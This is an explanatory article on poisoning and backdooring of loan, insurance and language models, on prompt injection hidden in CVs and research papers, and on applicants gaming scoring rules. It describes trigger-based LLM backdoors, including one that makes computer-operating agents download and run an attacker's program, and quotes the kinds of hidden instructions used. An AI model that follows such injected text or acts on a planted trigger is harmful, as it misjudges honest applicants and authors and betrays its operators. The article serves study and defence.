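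A backdoor works for any input to which the attacker adds the trigger. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tabular data, defines it as

F(T(x)) = y for every input x

where F is the trained model, T adds the trigger and y is the answer the attacker wants. The model must also stay nearly as accurate as before on inputs without the trigger. Unlike someone who poisons a single decision, the attacker need not know in advance which applications they will want approved.

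### A backdoor in the loan model

Suppose the lender's form asks for the purpose of the loan, and hardly anyone chooses "beekeeping". The model has a fourth input t, which is 1 for beekeeping loans and 0 for all others:

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + wt − 1

Before the attack w is 0, so the purpose makes no difference.

A dishonest broker picks beekeeping as the trigger because it is rare and any applicant can choose it. The broker then arranges fifty small beekeeping loans for accomplices, who repay every one, so the tainted records have correct labels. When the lender retrains on data in which beekeepers always repay, even those with heavy debts, the algorithm raises w to, say, 2. The exact value depends on how many such records there are and how strongly the training method penalises large weights.

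The lender tests the new model on records it held back from training. Nearly all of these have t = 0, so their scores are almost the same as before. If a few of the broker's loans are among them, the model correctly predicts that they were repaid, which slightly improves its test result.

Now the applicant with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), whom the lender refused at a score of −1.4, applies again and selects "beekeeping". The new score is −1.4 + 2 = 0.6, so the lender approves the loan. The income, debt and credit history are all accurate, so checking them against outside records would not reveal the attack.

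In experiments, backdoored models also score normally on tests and respond reliably to the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in several image classifiers, and the trigger worked at least 96.7 per cent of the time. On pictures of clothing, ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tested attacks on three neural networks using four tabular datasets, and in almost all cases the attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time.

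Some newer tabular models can be backdoored without retraining because they read a set of labelled example rows each time they make a prediction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* demonstrated such a backdoor by poisoning those rows. A conventional model trained beforehand on clean data was unaffected. A lender using the newer kind has to protect its example rows as carefully as a training set.

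### One insurance record, or two hundred

The number of tainted records an attacker needs varies greatly. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), working partly at the German insurer Debeka, attacked two kinds of insurance model in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. For each kind, they trained a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, which adds up the results of many small trees.

The first pair of models predicted health insurance claims from 11,123 training records. The researchers invented an accountant in York who smoked and had diabetes and heart disease, and gave this person an unrealistically low claim. Adding this one record halved the models' prediction for the same person. Predictions also fell quickly for invented people who shared only the disease, city and job. The models' overall error did not noticeably change.

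The other pair detected car insurance fraud and was trained on 12,335 records. Attackers usually needed at least 200 identical copies of a false record before the model stopped flagging even that record as fraud. When the researchers varied the copies to make them less conspicuous, most attacks failed even with 1,000. The best attack used a Mercedes, a make with only three entries in the training data. The neural network accepted the copied claim after 40 identical copies, but the trigger still needed more than 200 copies to work reliably on other claims.

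Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the health data was easier to poison because it had fewer features and some influential categories with rare values. Model size may also matter, since a much more complex version of the fraud trees was far easier to poison. Attackers face considerable practical obstacles in both cases. An insurer that removes duplicates would defeat an attack that relies on identical copies, and a trigger that includes a city or a disease helps only people who can plausibly claim to match it. But a lender has to test its own model, because it can't assume that an attacker needs any particular percentage of its data.

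### What ten false records do to an average

Robust statistics studies how to draw conclusions from data when some of it is wrong. Suppose a lender has 1,000 records of one feature with a mean of 0, and an attacker adds ten false records with a value of 10. The new mean is

(1,000 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 1,010 ≈ 0.099

The median, the middle value when the records are in order, moves up by only five places. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the median rises by about 0.0125. If the attacker writes 1,000 instead of 10, the mean jumps to 9.9, but the median is the same as with 10.

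Training a machine-learning model usually minimises an average error, which a few extreme records can distort just as they distort the mean of a dataset. One defence is to leave out the records with the largest errors during training.

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) describes an estimator's breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted data it tolerates before its error becomes unbounded. An attacker can move the mean any distance with a single record, but must falsify half the data to do the same to the median. Fewer false records can still make the median inaccurate. With 200 instead of ten, it moves to about 0.25.

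The median also becomes less accurate as the number of features grows. If the ten false records are extreme in all of 10,000 features, the median of each feature moves by only 0.0125, but the straight-line distance between the old and new medians is 0.0125 × √10,000 = 1.25. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that most natural ways of extending the median have an error that grows with the square root of the number of features. Better methods look for a direction in which the data is suspiciously spread out, then reduce the influence of the records responsible. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, made such methods fast enough for real data. These methods tolerate a fixed share of false records however many features there are, provided the genuine data meets certain assumptions.

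Loan data may not meet them. Honest applicants with unusual lives also look like outliers, and a method that gives them less weight will make the model worse for them. But the broker's fifty loans have ordinary values in every field except the purpose, and they barely move any average.

### How many documents poison a language model

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training text grow. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues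 (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the text it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more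 than 50.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work on models of any size. With 250, it worked on all the models, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model.

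Producing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

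Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the initial training text of models, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. A file path containing the name "anthropic" was meant to make the models download and run the attacker's program. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents that stated this rule as a fact. Poisoning with example conversations in which an assistant obeyed the rule produced a rate of only 3.2 per cent on the largest model.

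This doesn't mean that 250 documents can take over a computer, since the 0.1 per cent amounted to about half a million documents. Even with that many, the attack succeeded on only 10.5 per cent of requests when the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of the file path. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4 per cent, in a single training run. That is low, but a widely used system may receive the trigger many times.

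*SilentCall* (2026), which poisoned the fine-tuning of models that operate computers, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000. The required number seems to depend on the behaviour and the stage of training, and adding clean data does not seem to be a reliable defence.

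### Making a model do another job

In model hijacking, the attacker makes a model perform a task its owner did not intend. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) introduced the attack for image classifiers. The attacker first pairs each label of the new task with a label of the old one, so that "aeroplane" might stand for the digit 0 and "car" for 1. The attacker then uses a second model to disguise pictures of digits as the kind of picture the target model normally classifies, and adds them to the target's training data with the paired labels. After training, the attacker can submit a disguised digit and read the label "car" as 1.

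This worked on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The model recognised over 99 per cent of the disguised digits, and its accuracy on its original task fell by less than one percentage point. The attack worked less well with harder hidden tasks. When the hidden task was also to classify small photographs, the hijacked model got 58.6 per cent right.

Salem and colleagues treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, because a backdoor forces one chosen answer while a hijacked model gives different, useful answers to different inputs. A hijacker also has different motives, such as avoiding the cost of running a model or making the hijacked model's owner appear to offer an illegal service, like identifying people in pornography. Neither helps anyone get a loan, so hijacking is probably a smaller worry for lenders than for companies that offer models to the public.

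*Osmosis Distillation* (2026) describes how hijackers can also hide their task in small synthetic datasets that others download to reduce the training they need to do. Hijackers don't always need to poison data, so clean training data doesn't rule out hijacking. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) used models trained to recognise emotions to identify people, by comparing the models' outputs for an unknown face with their outputs for known ones. On one set of 40 people, two of the models picked the right person more than 60 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent by chance. The person misusing a model in this way may be its owner.

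### Keeping poison out and finding it afterwards

A provenance record shows where each training example came from and who has changed it. For web data, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined adopted the scheme. It stops someone from swapping a picture after buying an expired domain, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, and it can't show that a record was false from the start. A lender's provenance records should show which broker or officer supplied each figure. If one turns out to be dishonest, the lender can remove that person's records and retrain the model.

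Data filters are meant to detect bad records without information about who supplied them. One early method removes any record that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This works against attacks on overall accuracy but would miss the broker's beekeeping loans. Other filters look for outliers or unusual clusters, and Vassilev and colleagues report that these work better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. Two well-known filters failed against backdoors in malware classifiers when the poisoned samples carried correct labels. The difficulty has a theoretical basis, because without further assumptions a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data, such as beekeepers reliably repaying their loans.

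Another approach is to search the finished model for triggers. The lender could take 1,000 refused applications, change one field at a time and count how many the model then approves. This would expose a single-value trigger such as beekeeping. But a trigger could also combine several values, and a form with 20 fields and ten options for each has 200 single values and 1.14 million combinations of three. Search methods for image models use optimisation to avoid trying every possibility, but they generally rely on the trigger being a fixed pattern. An attacker can also build some backdoors so that no inspection will find them.

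Retraining on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean round of training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which fell from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. Graf and colleagues, who used poisoned comments to make models favour one brand over another, found that clean training removed more of the effect in larger models, the opposite of the trend in the computer-operating models. The experiments differ in behaviour, poison and model size, so it isn't clear which result would apply to a commercial model. An owner who retrains still has to test whether the backdoor is gone, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

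Voting gives a firmer guarantee against small attacks. The lender divides its records into, say, 50 separate groups, trains a model on each and follows the majority. A false record can affect only one model. If 40 models refuse an applicant and 10 approve, an attacker must flip at least 15 refusals to force a tie, which takes at least 15 false records. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Voting would help against a single poisoned record like the one in the health insurance experiment, but not against hundreds.

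Systems that learn from live feedback need limits on how fast outsiders can change them. A lender can hold new records back until someone has checked a sample, cap how many come from any one broker, and compare each new model with the old one on a fixed set of audited files before using it. Holding records back is a problem, especially for fraud and malware detectors, which have to keep up with new methods. The right cap depends on the model. A limit of 20 records per broker would have stopped every successful attack on the car insurance models, unless several brokers worked together, but it would not have stopped the single record that halved a health insurance prediction.

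## Hidden instructions to language models that make decisions

Some employers now use large language models to screen CVs, and some teachers, scientists and websites use them to grade work, review papers or moderate posts. Such a model may follow instructions written in the document it is judging, so an attacker doesn't have to poison the model to change its decision.

A loan model's formula multiplies the number in the income field by a weight, so that number cannot act as an instruction. A language model instead receives all its input as one sequence of tokens and produces a continuation. To screen a CV, the employer's software joins the employer's instructions, the job description and the CV into a single prompt. Markers usually show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the parts differently. If a sentence in the CV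 reads like an instruction from the employer, the model may follow it, which is known as prompt injection.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the model's interface, for example to make a bank's chatbot reveal its confidential settings. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a document, web page or email that someone else later gives to the model. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025), the indirect kind became widely known in March 2023. That month, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants and authors mostly have to use the indirect kind, since they can submit a document but cannot talk to the model that reads it.

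### One CV, from upload to shortlist

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) divides AI-assisted recruitment into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, short-listing and a final human decision. Suppose a firm wants an IT support specialist with five years' experience, and an applicant with two uploads a PDF that includes a few extra lines in tiny white type.

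A PDF specifies which characters to draw, where, and in what font, size and colour. Parsing software typically keeps the characters and drops the formatting, so the white lines look like the rest of the CV in the extracted text. The hidden text enters the decision system at this step, and every later automated stage receives it.

Next, the software turns the CV and the job description into lists of numbers that it can compare. A simple method counts the terms they share:

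similarity = shared terms / √(terms in job description × terms in CV)

Hidden text can raise a CV's score even when the screening system uses no language model and the text contains no instruction. Suppose a CV and a job advertisement each have ten terms and share four. Their cosine similarity is 4/√(10 × 10) = 0.40. If the applicant adds the six missing terms in white text, the CV has 16 terms and the similarity rises to 10/√(10 × 16) ≈ 0.79.

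If the firm uses a language model to score candidates, the hidden text can also contain instructions. It might include a command to rate this candidate above everyone else, or a statement that the employer has dropped the experience requirement. The software then sorts the candidates by score and passes the top few to a recruiter. The recruiter opens the PDF and sees an ordinary CV, but never sees the CV of the candidate who was pushed off the shortlist.

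### What real applicants hide

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for hidden text (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the flagged CVs hid only data, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advert. The researchers call this prompt injection too, but it is closer to ordinary evasion, because the text doesn't tell the model to do anything. Their percentages imply that only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

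These figures are rough. Hand checks suggested that about 14 per cent of the flagged CVs were harmless, for example because a template contained decorative text in the background colour. The researchers also examined 100 CVs that neither of their two detectors had flagged and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small is compatible with up to 3 per cent of such CVs containing hidden text, three times the rate they report.

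In the older of the two datasets, the share of flagged CVs was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. Applicants were therefore hiding keywords before language models became common in recruitment. The data does not show whether hiding text got anyone a job.

### Experiments on CV screening

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job. In one test, all ten candidates had five years' experience, and one CV contained a sentence instructing the model to rate that candidate above the others. The candidate rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The largest possible average gain was 4.5, because ten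 equal candidates start at an average rank of 5.5. When the sentence only praised the candidate, the candidate rose 4.2 places with DeepSeek but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

In another test, five candidates had ten years' experience and five had five years'. When a less experienced candidate's CV contained the instruction, DeepSeek ranked that candidate 6.5 places higher on average, and GPT-4o-mini 2.6 places higher. Even if DeepSeek had otherwise always ranked the less experienced five at the bottom, their average rank would have been 8, so the instruction must have raised it to 1.5 or better. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates the DeepSeek result.

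The advantage shrinks as more candidates use the trick. With DeepSeek and equally qualified candidates, the advantage almost vanished when 80 per cent of the CVs contained the sentence. The experiment covered one job and two short sentences, so it does not show what a more determined applicant could achieve.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested more models and more kinds of hidden text on 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. Each model rated the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if it raised the rating by at least one level. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, averaged over four positions for the hidden text in the CV.

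| Model | Direct order | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | Altered job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6 | 6.6 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 13.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 93.7 | 97.1 | 95.9 |

Text claiming that the employer had relaxed the requirements worked best on most models, probably because an employer might really say this and the model can't independently check who wrote it. Hidden keywords, by far the most common trick in the hireEZ data, generally worked worst. Applicants who use them may be targeting older keyword-matching software.

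The last two rows show the same model with different amounts of reasoning before it answers. A firm that reduces the reasoning to save money could lose most of its protection, so a success rate means little unless the tester also reports the reasoning setting.

CV screening is a noisy task even without an attack. Three people with hiring experience labelled 61 of the pairs, and all three agreed on only 20, of which they rejected 19. On average, the models rejected the candidates in those 19 pairs 94.7 per cent of the time without an attack, but only 57.6 per cent of the time with one.

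### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* revealed that 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Of the 18 such papers Lin found, ten told the model to write only a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave it an outline for the review, with impressive strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. There were probably more cases, because authors could hide a prompt in the version they sent for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

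A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden prompt was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A co-author at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. But all 18 papers contained instructions to praise them, and Lin argues convincingly that someone who only wanted to catch such reviewers would hide an instruction that didn't benefit the author, such as one to review a completely different paper.

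ICML has classed such prompts as scientific misconduct on its *Publication Ethics* page since that month. The organisers did not accept the ban on AI reviewing as an excuse, and compared the authors to someone who bribes a reviewer even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. They had found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but let them stand because the conference was about a week away. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion under its 2026 rules. If the prompt produces a positive review, the reviewer who relied on the model is also accountable.

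ICML then used the same technique against reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers of the 2026 conference hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both by chance. The organisers detected language-model use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

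The trap was easy to avoid, and it mainly caught reviewers who pasted a model's output straight into the review form. In a survey with 1,486 responses, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and many of them probably escaped detection.

The NeurIPS conference set similar traps in 2026, and at least one of them misled an honest reviewer. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put hidden text in it. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online.

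Lin's search in July 2025 found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that they had appeared there by November 2026. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper after its five authors confirmed that they had inserted instructions for an AI reviewer, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026).

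### How far hidden text moves AI reviewers and judges

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large test of AI reviewers, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They had 12 models, released up to May 2026, review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. They altered the font so that a person saw harmless words, such as a copyright notice, where the software read the instruction. The table shows results for about 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. The two right-hand columns cover only papers the model had scored below 8 out of 10 before the attack.

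| Model | Papers below 8 before the attack (%) | Of these, score rose (%) | Of these, reached 8 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 13.3 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 75.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.4 | 35.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The percentages for the Gemini models, which look far more vulnerable than GPT-5.4, are based on only about 40 papers each, because these models gave most papers at least 8 before any attack. ICLR had rejected roughly a quarter of the sample, so Gemini-3-Flash must have given 8 or more to nearly half of the rejected papers, which makes it a poor reviewer even without an attack.

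GPT-5.4's low figures are encouraging, but the main test used only one hidden instruction, placed at the start of the paper. In a separate test of Gemini-3-Flash on ICLR papers from 2023, Li and colleagues moved the instruction to the end, and the score rose for 91 per cent of the low-scoring papers. Changing the wording made a bigger difference. They did not run these variations on GPT-5.4, so an attacker who tried several positions and wordings might do better than 7.3 per cent. The test also left out defences and any human who might read the review.

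Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tried 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. The most effective kinds disguised the instruction with misspellings or split it into pieces. They raised the average score Mistral Small gave by almost 14 points on a scale from 0 to 35, enough to turn a weak reject into an accept. No kind changed Qwen3-30B's scores by more than about 2.3 points on average, although it is similar in size to Gemma3-27B, whose scores changed by up to 13.5. Some attacks lowered scores instead. False claims that other people admired the paper lowered its score from Falcon3-10B by about four points.

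Most of these attacks had little effect on GPT-5. But in the CV experiment by Mu and colleagues, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning raised the candidate's rating in about 91 per cent of cases. The tasks and hidden texts differed, so the amount of reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Sahoo and colleagues tested the commercial models on only 50 papers, 15 of which were blank conference templates.

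Developers also use language models as judges to grade answers from students or from other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on these judges, cites one study in which optimised injections succeeded 89 to 99 per cent of the time, and another in which an automated search for effective strings reached 73.8 per cent against Gemma-3-4B, a small model. Some optimised attacks use gradients, much like evasion attacks on classifiers. Simple methods can also work, and in the second study a plain order to override the task worked better than a more elaborate attack that bombarded the model with words.

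Language models can also be manipulated without hidden text or instructions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language made model judges give flawed solutions higher scores, and combining several techniques strengthened the effect. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) describes raising a research paper's scores by rewriting the abstract without changing the science. The strongest version raised scores by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, took about five minutes and cost $1. This kind of rewriting is hard to forbid because it looks just like ordinary editing.

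### Teaching a model which text to obey

The simplest defence is to put the document between clear markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. The employer can also add a warning about cheating. This takes little effort, but the warning is only more text in the prompt, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text inside a document has no authority. In training, the model sees documents with planted instructions and is rewarded for ignoring those instructions. In a related method, Mu and colleagues inserted an unrelated instruction into each of 10,000 ordinary examples, none of them CVs, and trained a model to point out the insertion instead of following it.

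They then compared this training with a one-line warning in the prompt. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over four positions in the CV. The last column shows how many honest candidates the model still rated as at least a potential match.

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Honest candidates accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| Warning in the prompt | 32.1 | 33.7 |
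| Extra training | 26.8 | 35.9 |
| Both | 16.0 | 26.8 |

With both defences, about one attack in six still succeeded, while the share of honest candidates who passed fell by two-fifths. Few employers would accept that trade-off if only one applicant in a hundred hides instructions. The warning alone made almost no difference against text that altered the job requirements, which succeeded 80.9 per cent of the time without it and 80.7 per cent with it.

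GPT-5.4's results show that newer models resist hidden demands for praise better, but they may not have learned to ignore instructions in documents. When Agarwal and colleagues tested their trap shortly before the 2026 submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. That instruction asked only for two harmless phrases. The models may have learned to reject instructions that look like cheating while still following others. If so, an attacker would try to make the instruction look innocent. The ICML test did not measure whether innocent-looking instructions can change a score, so this remains a guess.

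### Showing the model only what a person can see

Hidden text works because the software reads something that people don't. To detect it, Lin recommends that journals turn each page into an image, extract the text from the image and compare it with the text in the file. This check should also catch the altered fonts that Li and colleagues used, which a search for white or tiny type would miss.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors along these lines, and hireEZ now uses both. The first looks for tiny type, text close to the background colour and text that leaves almost no visible marks on the page, then asks a language model whether anything it finds looks deliberate. It takes 1.35 seconds per CV and costs about a hundredth of a cent. The second gives a model both the page images and the extracted text. It raises fewer false alarms, with an estimated precision of 92.7 per cent compared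 with 86.1 per cent for the first, but it costs 134 times as much and sometimes reports visible text as hidden.

General-purpose injection detectors did badly on the same material. In a test with 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text, one detector caught seven of the 100 and another caught five. A third caught 87, but only by flagging nearly all 10,000 CVs. These detectors look for instructions, so they can miss a hidden list of programming languages, which reads like any other part of a CV.

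An employer could go further and give the model only the text read from an image of the page, so that hidden text never reaches it. Errors in reading the image would then affect some honest applicants, and the model would still receive false claims written in plain black type.

### Limiting what the model may do

A decision system is safer if a successful injection can achieve little. The employer could have the language model fill in only a few fixed fields, such as years of experience and qualifications, and have ordinary software calculate the score. The model then couldn't follow a hidden instruction to rank a candidate first, because it wouldn't do the ranking. It should see one CV at a time, so that one applicant's CV can't affect how it treats the others. It also shouldn't be able to send emails or change records while it reads documents from strangers. This restriction matters most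 for AI agents, which can take such actions themselves.

These limits reduce the damage, but the extracted facts can still be false. An applicant can hide a sentence claiming ten years' experience, and the model may enter 10 in the experience field. As with the loan form, the employer has to check important facts against an outside source.

A recruiter who reads the visible CV can often tell that a candidate doesn't deserve the model's rating. But the rating may sway the recruiter, so it helps to read the CV first. A recruiter who reads only the shortlisted CVs will also never find the honest applicants whom an attack pushed off the list. The employer should have someone read a random sample of the rejected CVs and those just below the cut-off, where an applicant can miss the shortlist because someone else moved up one or two places.

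## When the people being judged adapt to the rules

A loan applicant who knows a lender's rules can game them without lying, by moving a credit-card balance into a partner's name or working overtime during the months the lender looks at.

Goodhart's law, from economics, describes the general problem: once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with books. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might want to count books when it selects pupils. If parents found out, they could fill an attic with cheap books that nobody reads, and the school could no longer learn much about a child from the count.

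### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between an institution and the people it judges. The institution moves first by committing to a rule f, which returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Each person sees the rule and may then change their features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′). If approval is worth b to them, they choose

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [b · f(x′) − c(x, x′)]

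Someone the rule already approves changes nothing. Anyone else looks for the lowest-cost change that would get them approved, and makes it if it costs less than b. An applicant planning to lie on the form also looks for the lowest-cost change, but in this model people give up if that change costs b or more.

The institution knows that people will respond like this and wants to make as many correct decisions as possible once they have. It therefore chooses f to maximise

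Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

where h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits to a move and the other responds to it.

How hard it is to find the best rule depends on what people's changes cost them. With books, a change costs the price of what the family ends up with minus the price of what it had. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm that can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that no fast general method can find even a rule that no small change would improve. These results concern worst cases,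 and a lender with only three features can work out a good rule by hand.

### Paying to reach the threshold

The lender still scores applicants with s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 1, where x₁ is income, x₂ is debt and x₃ is credit history, and approves those who score at least 0. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and each unit of change costs an applicant 1 for income, 2 for debt and 4 for credit history.

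| Feature | Points of score per unit | Cost per unit | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Debt | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| History | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Debt has the largest weight, but changing income is the cheapest way to raise the score. An applicant will spend up to 1, the value of the loan, which buys up to 2 points. The refused applicant with a true score of −1.4 needs 0.7 more units of income, which cost 0.7 and leave a gain of 0.3. Anyone with a true score above −2 can profitably do the same.

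A lender that wants only true scores of at least 0 has to raise the threshold to 2. The applicant at −1.4 would have to spend 1.7 to get a loan worth 1, and so gives up. Someone at −0.1 would have to spend 1.05 and also gives up, while someone at exactly 0 breaks even. This solves the lender's problem by the measure that Hardt and colleagues use.

Its honest customers, however, are worse off. An applicant with a true score of 0.5 used to pass without doing anything. Now they must spend 0.75 on raising their income to gain the 1.5 points they lack, which leaves them a quarter of the loan's value.

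*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) provides a measure of this cost, called social burden:

B₊(f) = E[min over x′ with f(x′) = 1 of c(x, x′) | y = 1]

Here y = 1 means the person deserves approval, so the burden is the average effort deserving people must make to get it. If the true scores of creditworthy applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the lender has the following options.

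| Threshold | Who gets a loan | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True scores above −2 | 0 |
| 1 | True scores above −1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | True scores above 0 | 0.25 |

The paper proves that this trade-off is general. As an institution makes its rule more accurate against gaming, the burden on deserving people never falls and may rise. An institution that looks only at its own accuracy will not notice this burden.

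The burden is also uneven. Suppose every change takes one applicant twice as much effort, perhaps because their employer offers no overtime. Raising their score by more than 1 point isn't worth it to them, so with a true score of 0.5 they fall short of the threshold of 2, and the lender loses a good customer. Lowering the threshold to 1 would let this applicant in, but also everyone who games easily and has a true score above −1, so no single threshold is right for both groups.

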